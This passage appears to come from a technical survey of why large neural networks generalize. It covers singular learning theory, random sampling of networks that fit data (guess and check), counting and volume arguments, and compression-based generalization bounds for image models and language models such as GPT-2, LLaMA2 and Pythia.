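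With N symbols and M states, the table has MN entries. Each entry has N − 1 free probabilities for the symbol, M − 1 for the state and 2 for the three possible moves, or M + N in total. If a program uses only C entries, the others can take any values, like the weights of a silent unit in the small tanh network. The program then constrains at most C(M + N) directions, so λ is at most C(M + N)/2. The full table has MN(M + N) parameters, so λ is far below half the parameter count when a program uses only a small share of the entries.

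Their example is a three-symbol, two-state machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has 6 × 5 = 30 parameters, so λ would be 15 if the model were regular. One family of solutions has 14 free dimensions, so λ is at most 8. Estimates of λ from random sampling ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with large errors. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) relates λ to a machine's internal structure and notes that when data are scarce, a slightly wrong machine with a low λ can be more probable than a correct one. Similarly, the Boolean network with σw = 1 settled on functions simpler than the target.

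*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a result in the other direction, from λ to program length. Let M(data) be the probability that a universal computer fed coin tosses prints output that begins with the data. For a broad class of computable models, −log M(data) is at most the model's free energy, which includes a λ log n term, plus a constant that does not depend on the data.

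The proof constructs a single program that draws random weights and then prints random data from the model with those weights. The program starts with coarse weights and adds digits as it goes, so that rounding changes the log-probability of example t by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the program runs. The program therefore produces any data set with a probability within a factor of e^1.64, or 5.2, of its average probability over all weight settings. An earlier two-part code by Urdshals and colleagues, which has the same λ log n term, inspired the construction.

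A model with a low λ therefore gives a short code for its data, apart from the fixed length needed to describe the model. The inequality is only an upper limit, though, and the data may have a much shorter program unrelated to the model. For neural networks, nobody has proved a counterpart to Clift and colleagues' result that a function with a short program must take up a large volume. The five-input function that never appeared shows that such a result cannot hold for every simple function unless the constants are large.

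### From random weights to trained networks

Louis separates two hypotheses that are both needed to explain good generalization. The first is that random weights strongly favour simple functions, and the Boolean experiments support it directly. The second is that, among the functions that fit the data, SGD finds each one with a probability roughly proportional to its prior probability.

Mingard and colleagues tested them together by predicting how complex the trained functions would be from only random weights and the target. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all rows has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. For 64 examples, this is about 0.1% if ε is 10%, and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if ε is 50%. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the average probability that the five most accurate functions at that level would fit the examples.

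The predictions matched the trained networks well across targets of varying complexity and different amounts of data. Mingard and colleagues measured the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It averaged about 0.27 between prediction and result, compared with 2.26 between the two trained networks. The calculation requires the full target function, so it explains the results but could not have forecast the error on an unknown target. In a related test with squared error, a network of width 16,384 with only its last layer trained gave results similar to those of an ordinary network of width 64.

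Mingard and colleagues found one exception when they trained ReLU networks with squared error. A large σw made generalization worse, although it hardly changes the prior of these networks. They attribute this to the fixed targets of −1 and 1, which make the scale of the weights matter and lead training from large weights to solutions with small margins. In this case, the starting weights affected which function training found in a way that P(f) does not capture.

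## Networks drawn at random from those that fit the data

Mingard and colleagues used random weights to predict which functions training would find. A more direct test is to skip training and keep drawing complete sets of random weights until the network labels every training example correctly. The resulting network is a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the data. Since no optimizer was involved, if the network also does well on new examples, the architecture must be the reason.

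*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure guess and check. A network with far more weights than examples has weight settings that fit the training data and fail on everything else. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues report that a LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, can label its whole training set correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Their volume hypothesis is that such settings are rare, and that those that generalize well fill much more of the parameter space.

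### From a share of the weights to a number of examples

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, 2024) proved that guess and check works under a certain condition. Suppose some weight settings give the correct label for every input, and let p be the probability that a random draw is one of them.

Imagine writing down the list of random draws before seeing any data. Guess and check stops at the latest when it reaches a correct function, which takes 1/p draws on average, so it is effectively choosing from a list of about 1/p functions. By the same calculation as for the Boolean functions, a function with an error above ε passes n examples with a probability of less than e^(−εn). The expected number of bad functions on the list that pass is therefore less than about e^(−εn)/p, and this becomes small once n exceeds log(1/p)/ε. The full theorem says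 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if n is larger than

(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

The parameter count does not appear in this formula, but it could still affect the bound through p. Any particular setting of a million weights is extremely improbable, so the bound is useful only if very many settings give the correct function.

### Hiding a small network inside a large one

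Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the labels. Each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including zero.

For example, the teacher and the large network might each have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, with 10 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the large network. The large network computes the teacher's function if ten of its units copy the teacher's weights and the other 990 have zero output weight. This fixes 1,000 input weights and all 1,000 output weights, and leaves the other 99,000 input weights free. The probability p is therefore at least Q^(−2,000), whereas a particular setting of all 101,000 weights has probability Q^(−101,000).

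With four values per weight, log(1/p) is at most 2,773, so about 27,800 examples are enough for at most 10% error with 95% confidence. A bound based on all 101,000 weights would require 1.4 million examples, and one based on the teacher's 1,010 weights would require 14,000. The theorem also limits the share of networks with more than 10% error among those that fit the data. With 30,000 examples, that share is almost certainly less than one part in 10¹⁶.

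Copying the teacher fixes more parameters in deeper networks, because each copied unit must give zero weight to every idle unit in the layer below. For a layer of 1,000 units above another layer of 1,000, copying ten teacher units fixes 10,010 weights and biases. That is close to the geometric mean of the teacher's 110 and the large network's 1,001,000. Buzaglo and colleagues show that fewer parameters need to be fixed if each unit has an extra parameter that multiplies its weighted input, as in some common normalization methods. Setting this multiplier and the bias to zero makes the unit's output zero, so the weights leading out of it can take any value. Copying the teacher then fixes only 2,100 parameters in that layer.

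The argument depends on redundancy, which Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate with a toy programming language. Every program is a string of C random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. As with Levin's coin-toss programs, a program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however large C is. If the language instead allows nothing after the marker, and all valid programs of up to C bits are equally likely, the short program loses its advantage and the number of examples needed depends on C, even though the language can express the same functions.

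Nobody knows how small a teacher for real photographs could be. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the error of real networks on ImageNet, assuming four values per weight. For a ResNet18 with 30% error, the teacher could have an eighth of the channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For a ResNet50 with 25% error, it could have a twentieth, or about 159,000 parameters. These teachers would have to classify ImageNet perfectly, which no network of any size had done. Their analysis also covers teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

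### Weights that can take any value

If weights vary continuously, a random weight is never exactly zero, so the exact copies have no volume. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) found a different way to embed a small ReLU network in a large one. The small network has width w and depth d (not the parameter count), and the large one has width W and depth D. Each weight is drawn uniformly from [−M, M]. A network fits the data if all its outputs are within τ of the training labels. Its error is the probability that its output on a new input is more than τ from the true value.

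The construction first extends the small network to depth D by adding layers that pass its signals on unchanged. Each layer of the large network then contains w working units and W − w spare ones.

- The spare units have strongly negative biases and very small weights from the working units. The input to each spare ReLU stays below zero, so its output is exactly zero.
- The weights leading out of the spare units multiply zero, so they can take any value.
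- The weights between working units can vary within a narrow interval around the small network's values, as long as the output moves by less than τ/2.

The network has about wWD restricted weights, which are those from the w working units to all W units in each layer. If each is confined to a fraction 1/q of its range, these settings fill about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space. On average, the settings that fit n examples but have an error above t fill at most e^(−tn) of it. The restricted settings therefore fill more of the space than the high-error ones once tn exceeds wWD log q. A small change in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with d, which makes log q roughly proportional to d. The error is then at most of order wdWD/n.

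Suppose a network with w = 10 and d = 2 explains the data, and the large network has W = 1,000 and D = 10. Then wdWD is 200,000, a fiftieth of the large network's roughly ten million weights. With a million examples, wdWD/n is 0.2.

That figure leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large here. Madhow and Wang's theorem contains a factor of

(d + 2) log(16MwD(pX + 2)/τ)

for p inputs between −X and X and τ of at most 1. With ten inputs, X = M = 1 and τ = 0.01, this factor is about 58, where the short formula has d = 2. The numerator becomes 5.8 million, multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. Even if that constant were 1, guaranteeing 10% error would take 58 million examples. A bound based on all ten million weights would have a logarithm too, so the comparison between the two means more than either number.

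The next table keeps w = 10 and d = 2 and varies the large network.

| Width W | Depth D | All weights, about W²D | wdWD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 million | 200,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 billion | 2 million | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 million | 2 million | 50 |

The bound still grows with the size of the large network. Making that network ten times wider multiplies the weight count by 100 and the bound by 10, while making it ten times deeper multiplies both by 10. The small network has only about 200 weights, so at W = 1,000 and D = 10 the bound is a thousand times what the small network's size alone would suggest. The bound can't explain why wider networks often do better, although an upper bound can grow while the actual error falls.

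The bound holds for every small network that explains the data, so the most favourable one determines the guarantee, even if we don't know which network it is.

### When some of the labels are wrong

If m of the n labels are wrong, a network that fits every label must disagree with the true labels on those m examples. Madhow and Wang prove that the error is then at most of order W(wD + m)d/n, if the weights can be large enough.

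The proof needs a fairly small network that also fits the wrong labels. Madhow and Wang build one by adding a spike to the small network's output at each corrupted example, narrow enough that it almost certainly leaves the output on the other training examples unchanged. Each spike uses four ReLU units, and the spikes are spread over the layers. The large network must have room for them, and with W = 1,000 and D = 10 it can fit about 2,400. The random network need not contain any spikes, because their only purpose is to show that enough settings fit the data.

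In the example above, each wrong label adds Wd = 2,000 to the numerator, so 100 wrong labels double it. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, this part of the bound stays at 2,000 times that share, regardless of how much data there is. At this width, the bound is therefore informative only if fewer than one label in 2,000 is wrong, even ignoring the logarithms. Zhang and colleagues' networks still generalized to some extent with a far larger share of wrong labels.

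### Guess and check on real images

Guess and check, which draws networks at random until one fits the training data, soon becomes too slow as the training set grows. Random guesses would match 32 binary labels about once in four billion attempts. Randomly drawn networks need fewer attempts because they tend to compute simple functions, but the number needed still rises exponentially with the number of images. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They found that randomly drawn networks that fit these images were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD, and that wider networks were more accurate.

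They compared only networks with a similar training loss. Scaling up a ReLU network's weights can lower this loss without changing its classifications, so they first rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the networks found by guess and check have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first classifies every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged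 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not change, because it depends only on how the networks classify images.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore be uncommon among those that fit the training data.

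### Wider networks and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein varied the size of LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets, using up to 32 training images, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. They attribute an effect of size to the architecture if it appears in both the randomly drawn networks and those trained with SGD, and to SGD if it appears only in the trained ones.

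| | Random networks that fit | Networks trained by SGD | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same accuracy | Better | About the same |
| More depth | Worse | The same or worse | Lower |

By this test, extra width helps because of SGD, and extra depth hurts because of the architecture. Parameter counting predicts that both hurt, so it is right about depth here and wrong about width. Redundancy can explain why extra width doesn't hurt the random networks, but not why it helps the trained ones.

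Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps random networks. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result but found that it depended on how the loss was rescaled. When they instead divided each output by the maximum rate at which it changed with the input, wider random networks did worse than narrower ones with the same loss. Peleg and Hein's main result uses average accuracy, which needs no rescaling. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

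*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries, using a product of weight matrices as the model. One experiment used 15 such sums of a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

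As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of a random product become almost independent. Matching the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than a single draw that ignores the data. The proof covers linear and tanh networks, among others. In linear networks, however, guess and check approaches perfect recovery of a rank-one target as depth increases, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. In the experiments with linear and tanh networks, gradient descent from small weights did well at every width and depth.

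The counting bounds grow with width, so for a fixed number of examples they guarantee nothing once the network is wide enough. Alexander and colleagues' result on width is therefore consistent with them. The result on depth differs from what Peleg and Hein observed, but its rank-one target is the kind of matrix that deep products are biased towards. Images of digits may not suit deep networks in the same way, at least with so few examples.

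### How much the optimizer adds

Those who credit the optimizer can also point to a mechanism, because gradient descent favours large margins in some settings. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews the proofs. For a linear classifier on two classes that a plane can separate, the direction of the weights converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For many ReLU networks, gradient descent approaches a solution that meets the necessary conditions for the largest margin relative to the size of the weights, but may not reach that margin. Peleg and Hein found larger margins in wider networks trained by SGD, and only slightly larger ones in wider random networks. But convergence can be extremely slow, and Vardi notes that it is unclear whether margin bounds for nonlinear networks are tight enough to explain their performance in practice.

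Those who credit the architecture can point to what happens with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, which are far too large for guess and check. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, so the number of settings was finite. They estimated how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics:

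- Start from some setting and propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights.
- Accept the move with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this exceeds 1, where g is the current estimate of how many settings have a given pair of accuracies.
- Raise the estimate for the pair where the walk ends up, which discourages it from returning there.
- Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers.

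The advantage of gradient training over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew, in tests of three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, while Yang and colleagues used much larger samples and found that typical solutions often matched or beat SGD. Even there, the effect disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

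We would expect a trend like this from the counting argument. If a random solution has an error of at most about log(1/p)/n, more data leaves less error for an optimizer to remove. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that bad solutions are an exponentially small share of those that fit, so an algorithm that generalizes badly must strongly favour them. SGD does not sample uniformly, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a preference, so SGD could still do worse than a random draw.

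Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes depends on data outside the training set, so saying that good solutions fill most of the volume nearly restates the observation that randomly drawn solutions generalize. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, which a prior over functions describes without reference to any test set.

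Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume of the low-loss region around networks trained on MNIST, using as many as all 60,000 training images. They moved from each trained network in 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1, and calculated the volume from the distances. Networks that had also fitted deliberately mislabelled images had much smaller regions, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

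However, large volume did not always mean good generalization. Fan and colleagues measured the regions of networks trained on large amounts of data, using only a small part of that data for the measurement. These regions were smaller than those of networks trained on the small part alone, even though the networks trained on more data did far better on new images. Adding data shrank almost all the regions, but those of the poor solutions shrank faster, until the better solutions had the larger regions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, gradient descent found the solutions with large regions at every training set size. On two other tasks, a spiral classification problem and modular arithmetic, it sometimes found solutions with smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that on these tasks many small regions could have more total volume than a few large ones,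 which their method cannot detect because it measures one region at a time.

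## Trained networks that compress to small files

The size of the file that stores a large network is much easier to measure than how much of the parameter space gives a particular function, and it leads to a similar guarantee. If a network fits its training data and its weights compress to few enough bits, it will almost certainly do well on new data, however many parameters it has.

### From probability to file size

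Suppose someone picks a function before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average over n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the true error exceeds the training error by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training selects it for its low error on those same examples, and among enough functions some will fit by luck. The bound for countable classes that Wilson recommends gets around this. Its proof divides a small total chance of failure, δ, among all the functions in advance:

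- Before seeing the data, list the functions and give each function h a probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1.
- Allow each function a chance of failure of δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) gives t = √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).
- The chance that any function at all exceeds its own t is at most the sum of these allowances, which is δ.

The guarantee holds for every function on the list at once, so it also holds for the one that training selects. The list must be countable, and networks on a computer meet this requirement because a computer stores each weight with limited precision and can represent only finitely many networks.

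To bring in file size, let P(h) be 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits in the file that stores h. These probabilities add up to at most 1 if no valid file is the beginning of another. Stating the file's length first ensures this and adds only about 2 log₂ C bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

true error ≤ training error + √((0.69C + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

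It doesn't matter that C is unknown until training ends, because the file format fixes the probability of every possible file in advance. Measuring the trained network's file only looks up one of these probabilities. A researcher who tries 16 formats and keeps the smallest file has to add four bits to identify the format. The program that decodes the file and runs the network adds no bits, because it doesn't depend on the data.

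The formula doesn't include the parameter count d. Storing d weights of 32 bits each takes at most 32d bits, so d only sets an upper limit on the compressed size C. C can be far below this limit. For example, a network with a billion weights fits in a tiny file if the weights are all equal.

### Thirty kilobytes for ImageNet

Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than random guessing. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, this means an error below 99.9%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) presented the first such bounds for networks and problems of practical size, obtained by training networks in the usual way and then compressing them. The paper also describes a hypothetical network with 90% accuracy on the training images and 70% on test images that compresses to 30 KiB. The formula gives the following guarantee for it:

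- 30 KiB is 30 × 1,024 × 8 = 245,760 bits, so 0.69C is about 170,000. For 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is only 3.
- There are 1.28 million training images, so dividing by 2n gives 0.067. The square root is 0.26.
- The training error is 10%, so the true error is at most 36%. The measured error is 30%.

The files in 2018 were about ten times as large. At 300 KiB, the formula guarantees only that the error is below 92%, which is non-vacuous but not useful in practice. For five million uncompressed 32-bit weights, the square root is 6.6, so the formula guarantees nothing.

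PAC-Bayes bounds, which many of these papers use, save bits by replacing the single network with a distribution over networks that perform about equally well. If any of 1,000 equally probable networks is acceptable, a sender who lets the receiver end up with any one of them can save log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) brought such bounds much closer to measured error. According to Wilson, one of its bounds guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a measured error of 14.25% without regularization.

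### Training a few hundred numbers

The 2022 paper's small files come from training each network inside a random subspace. The weights start at random values and can move only along k randomly chosen directions, so training adjusts k numbers, however many weights there are. The file needs to contain only those k numbers, rounded, and the seed of the random number generator that produced the starting weights and the directions.

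The smallest k that solves a task to a given standard is the task's intrinsic dimension for that network. It can be very low when the network has already been trained on other data. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Adjusting only 200 numbers to adapt it to a new task achieved 90% of the performance of fine-tuning all its parameters.

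The bound explains why fine-tuning such a large model on a small data set need not cause overfitting. The original 335 million weights were fixed before anyone looked at the new examples, so they count as part of the decoding program. If each of the 200 numbers takes eight bits, the file has 1,600 bits, and with 10,000 examples the true error is at most 24 percentage points above the training error. However, most of what the model has learned came from the original training, and Urdshals and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the whole model.

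### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero, so they bounded the loss of a smoothed model that guesses at random a small share of the time. They trained the models inside a random subspace of low-rank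 updates, a method they call SubLoRA. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters, and the bounds improved as the models grew. But there are far fewer documents than parameters, so the compression had to be extreme, and the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted every token as an example instead. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. This raised n to 9 billion for one data set and 1.2 trillion for another, so much larger files could still give useful bounds. Rounding the weights of published models made their files small enough. The LLaMA2 models in the table, which Meta released in 2023, are rounded to two bits per weight.

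| Model | Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing | Bound on wrong next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.52 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.14 | 14.97 | 56.2% |

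All the bounds are non-vacuous, but within each family they get worse as the models get larger. At two bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the formula is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's training error is only about 5 percentage points lower, so its bound is worse. When every weight gets the same number of bits, file size is proportional to the parameter count, so the bound penalizes larger parameter counts. SubLoRA avoids this because the number of trained coefficients doesn't have to grow with the network.

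To test whether the bounds reflect only word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. The best table, with k = 1, had a bound of 10.5 bits. With k = 4, the bound was 22.4 bits, worse than guessing, because the table stored so many combinations. A GPT-2 limited to four tokens of context had a bound of 7.9 bits.

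Compression also affects what a model remembers. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and, separately, on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the regular ones. A network that has memorised random data has to store all of it in its weights.

### How far the bounds are from measured error

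Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on antibody sequences, with a vocabulary of 29 tokens. For the model with 94 million parameters, the measured loss on new sequences was 21% of the loss from guessing, while the bound was 33%. With 377 million parameters, the measured loss fell to 19%, but the bound rose to 50%.

The token-level bounds also apply only to the contexts in the data set. They limit the average loss if someone drew new next tokens for those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues defend this by pointing out that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well by memorising. They also estimated this average loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that it closely tracked the models' accuracy on other language tasks.

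Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the formula for models whose training data grow with their size. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let C now be the file size per training token, measured in nats (units of 1.44 bits). With b bits per weight, C = 0.69bd/n, and d/n stays at about 1/20 however large the model is. The gap between the loss of the rounded, smoothed model on new tokens and the original model's training loss is at most

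C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the increase in loss from rounding,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Earlier bounds multiplied the large factor log V by √C. Here it multiplies C, which is much smaller when C is well below 1.

With b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is roughly a tenth. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new tokens is about 1.8 nats per token, of which the first term contributes 1.2 and the smoothing term, √(2C), about 0.5. The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give about 11. The bound therefore keeps the loss on new tokens far below that of guessing, but still allows it to be nearly double the training loss. In practice, the gap is tiny when a model sees each training token only once or a few times.

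The bound was evaluated on Pythia, a family of open language models, with the weights rounded to four bits. It improved as the models grew, but only because the training loss, the variation in loss and the rounding error all fell. The two largest terms in the bound stayed the same because the number of bits per training token did not change.

### Measuring information from the training curve

Finzi and colleagues avoided the parameter count altogether by estimating how much information passes from the data into the weights during training. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, both train their copies on it, and the sender encodes the next token with the updated network. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses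 on each token as it was encoded. Subtracting the length of the data when encoded with the finished network leaves an estimate of the information in its weights.

If a network trains on a billion tokens with an average loss of 3.0 nats per token during training and a final loss of 2.5, its weights contain at most about half a billion nats of information, however many weights it has.

For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, so a model with four times as many parameters held about twice as much information, even though it was trained on four times as much data. The information per token therefore falls as models grow, and so does the bound. At the sizes tested, the estimate was still larger than the four-bit file. Finzi and colleagues expect it to become smaller than the file somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The argument is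 not fully rigorous, because the finished network may not give the shortest encoding of the data. If a shorter one exists, the subtraction removes too much and the estimate is too low.

### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson thinks neither the random-label experiment nor overparametrization in general requires a new theory. The old bounds require only a preference for some functions over others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, rather than a rule that excludes some functions. In earlier work by Finzi, Wilson and a colleague, networks with a mild preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data were only approximately symmetric. In Wilson's view, the best model is very flexible but has a preference for functions with short descriptions, and a large neural network is one such model.

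The bounds still don't explain why training finds functions that compress well, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. They show that larger models should need fewer bits per weight if the loss is nearly flat in enough directions, because rounding errors in those directions barely change the loss. Their measurements suggest that the loss is this flat, but the researchers can't explain why.

Wilson also claims that larger networks take less total memory to store after training than smaller ones. The evidence on language models is mixed. SubLoRA gave better bounds for larger models, but the rounded LLaMA2 files grow with the parameter count. Finzi and colleagues' estimates of total information also grow with model size, although their larger models were trained on more data. Wilson suggests that larger networks may have a stronger compression bias because flat solutions take up a larger share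 of their parameter space.

*Position* makes a different objection to the 2022 compression bounds. Modern networks often reach almost zero training error, while their compressed versions can have a much higher one. If a bound is computed with this extra error to get a small file, it may reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network generalizes. The paper also reports that the complexity term in these bounds hardly changed with the number of training examples, so it did not capture how the learning problem changes with more data. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a network that learns the same rule from more examples doesn't need a longer file. But the bound then improves with more data only because the formula divides by n. The objection about training error is weaker for the language models with rounded weights, which still write fluent text.

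### Shorter names for larger volumes

Urdshals and colleagues connect file size to the volume of parameter space through a new version of Rissanen's two-part code. The sender and receiver share an architecture and agree on a finite list of functions. Every function the network can compute is within a tolerance ε of some function on the list. In the first part of the message, the sender names a function from the list instead of sending a set of rounded parameters.

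If a fraction v of the parameter space produces a function to within ε, the function's code takes log₂(1/v) bits. A function that occupies a quarter of the space takes two bits, and one that occupies a millionth takes about 20. The classical grid gives every cell a code of the same length, even if thousands of cells produce the same function.

The disc, strip and cross used earlier to illustrate the learning coefficient λ lie in a square with an area of 4. At ε = 0.0001, the name takes 13.6 bits for the disc, 6.6 for the strip and 4.2 for the cross.

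As in Rissanen's code, more precision lengthens the first part of the message and shortens the second. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n. Since the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, the first part then takes about λ log n instead of (d/2) log n. Urdshals and colleagues prove this for independent data from a distribution that the model can express. The exact result also subtracts the small multiplicity term that appears in the free energy.

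They then argue less formally that rounding a network's weights while keeping the increase in loss below ε should take about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. A network with a low λ for its size should therefore tolerate coarser rounding. This compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but a cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still not fit inside it, if the region is very thin in some directions. Redundant directions in trained networks often combine many weights, so rounding each weight separately may take more bits than the volume suggests.

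### Compressing the Pythia models

To test the connection, Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used copies of each model saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training, and measured how far they could compress each copy before its loss rose by 0.5 nats per token. This is a lenient threshold, since such a rise means the model assigns the correct token about 40% less probability on average.

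They estimated λ with a version of Lau and colleagues' sampling method. Each step follows the gradient of the loss and adds random noise, while a penalty keeps the weights from drifting too far away. The estimate is

30 × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network),

where 30 is a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For the largest model, one estimate took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

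The clearest results came from quantization, which restricts every weight to a small set of evenly spaced values. As training went on, the estimated λ rose and the networks needed more values per weight to stay within the allowance. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two was almost linear, with straight lines explaining at least 98% of the variation, though these fits leave out some of the saved copies. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the lines were fitted to the number of values itself. Both can look straight over a narrow range.

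Other methods gave rougher agreement:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of narrower ones usually worked less well as λ rose, but for the largest model the relation levelled off late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher λ. Noise of the same size for every weight gave no simple pattern.
- Removing randomly chosen attention heads, which are components that combine information from different tokens, gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

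Both λ and the difficulty of compression rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Urdshals and colleagues found that plots against the training step looked similar to plots against λ. A stronger test would compare networks that are at the same stage of training but differ in λ.

The true λ of a large language model is also unknown, so nobody can check the estimates directly. The mathematical guarantees for the sampling method rest on conditions that not all neural networks meet. The method is unstable at the theoretically recommended sampling strength, and the estimates change with that strength. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only between copies of the same model, using the same settings.

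Their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they describe as unrealistic. With the multiplier of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss was 3.3 nats per token above the trained network's, far outside the region of tiny errors in which λ is defined. For λ = 300 and a trillion tokens, λ log n is about 1.5 kilobytes, less than a page of plain text.

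## Language models, where the parameter count still predicts

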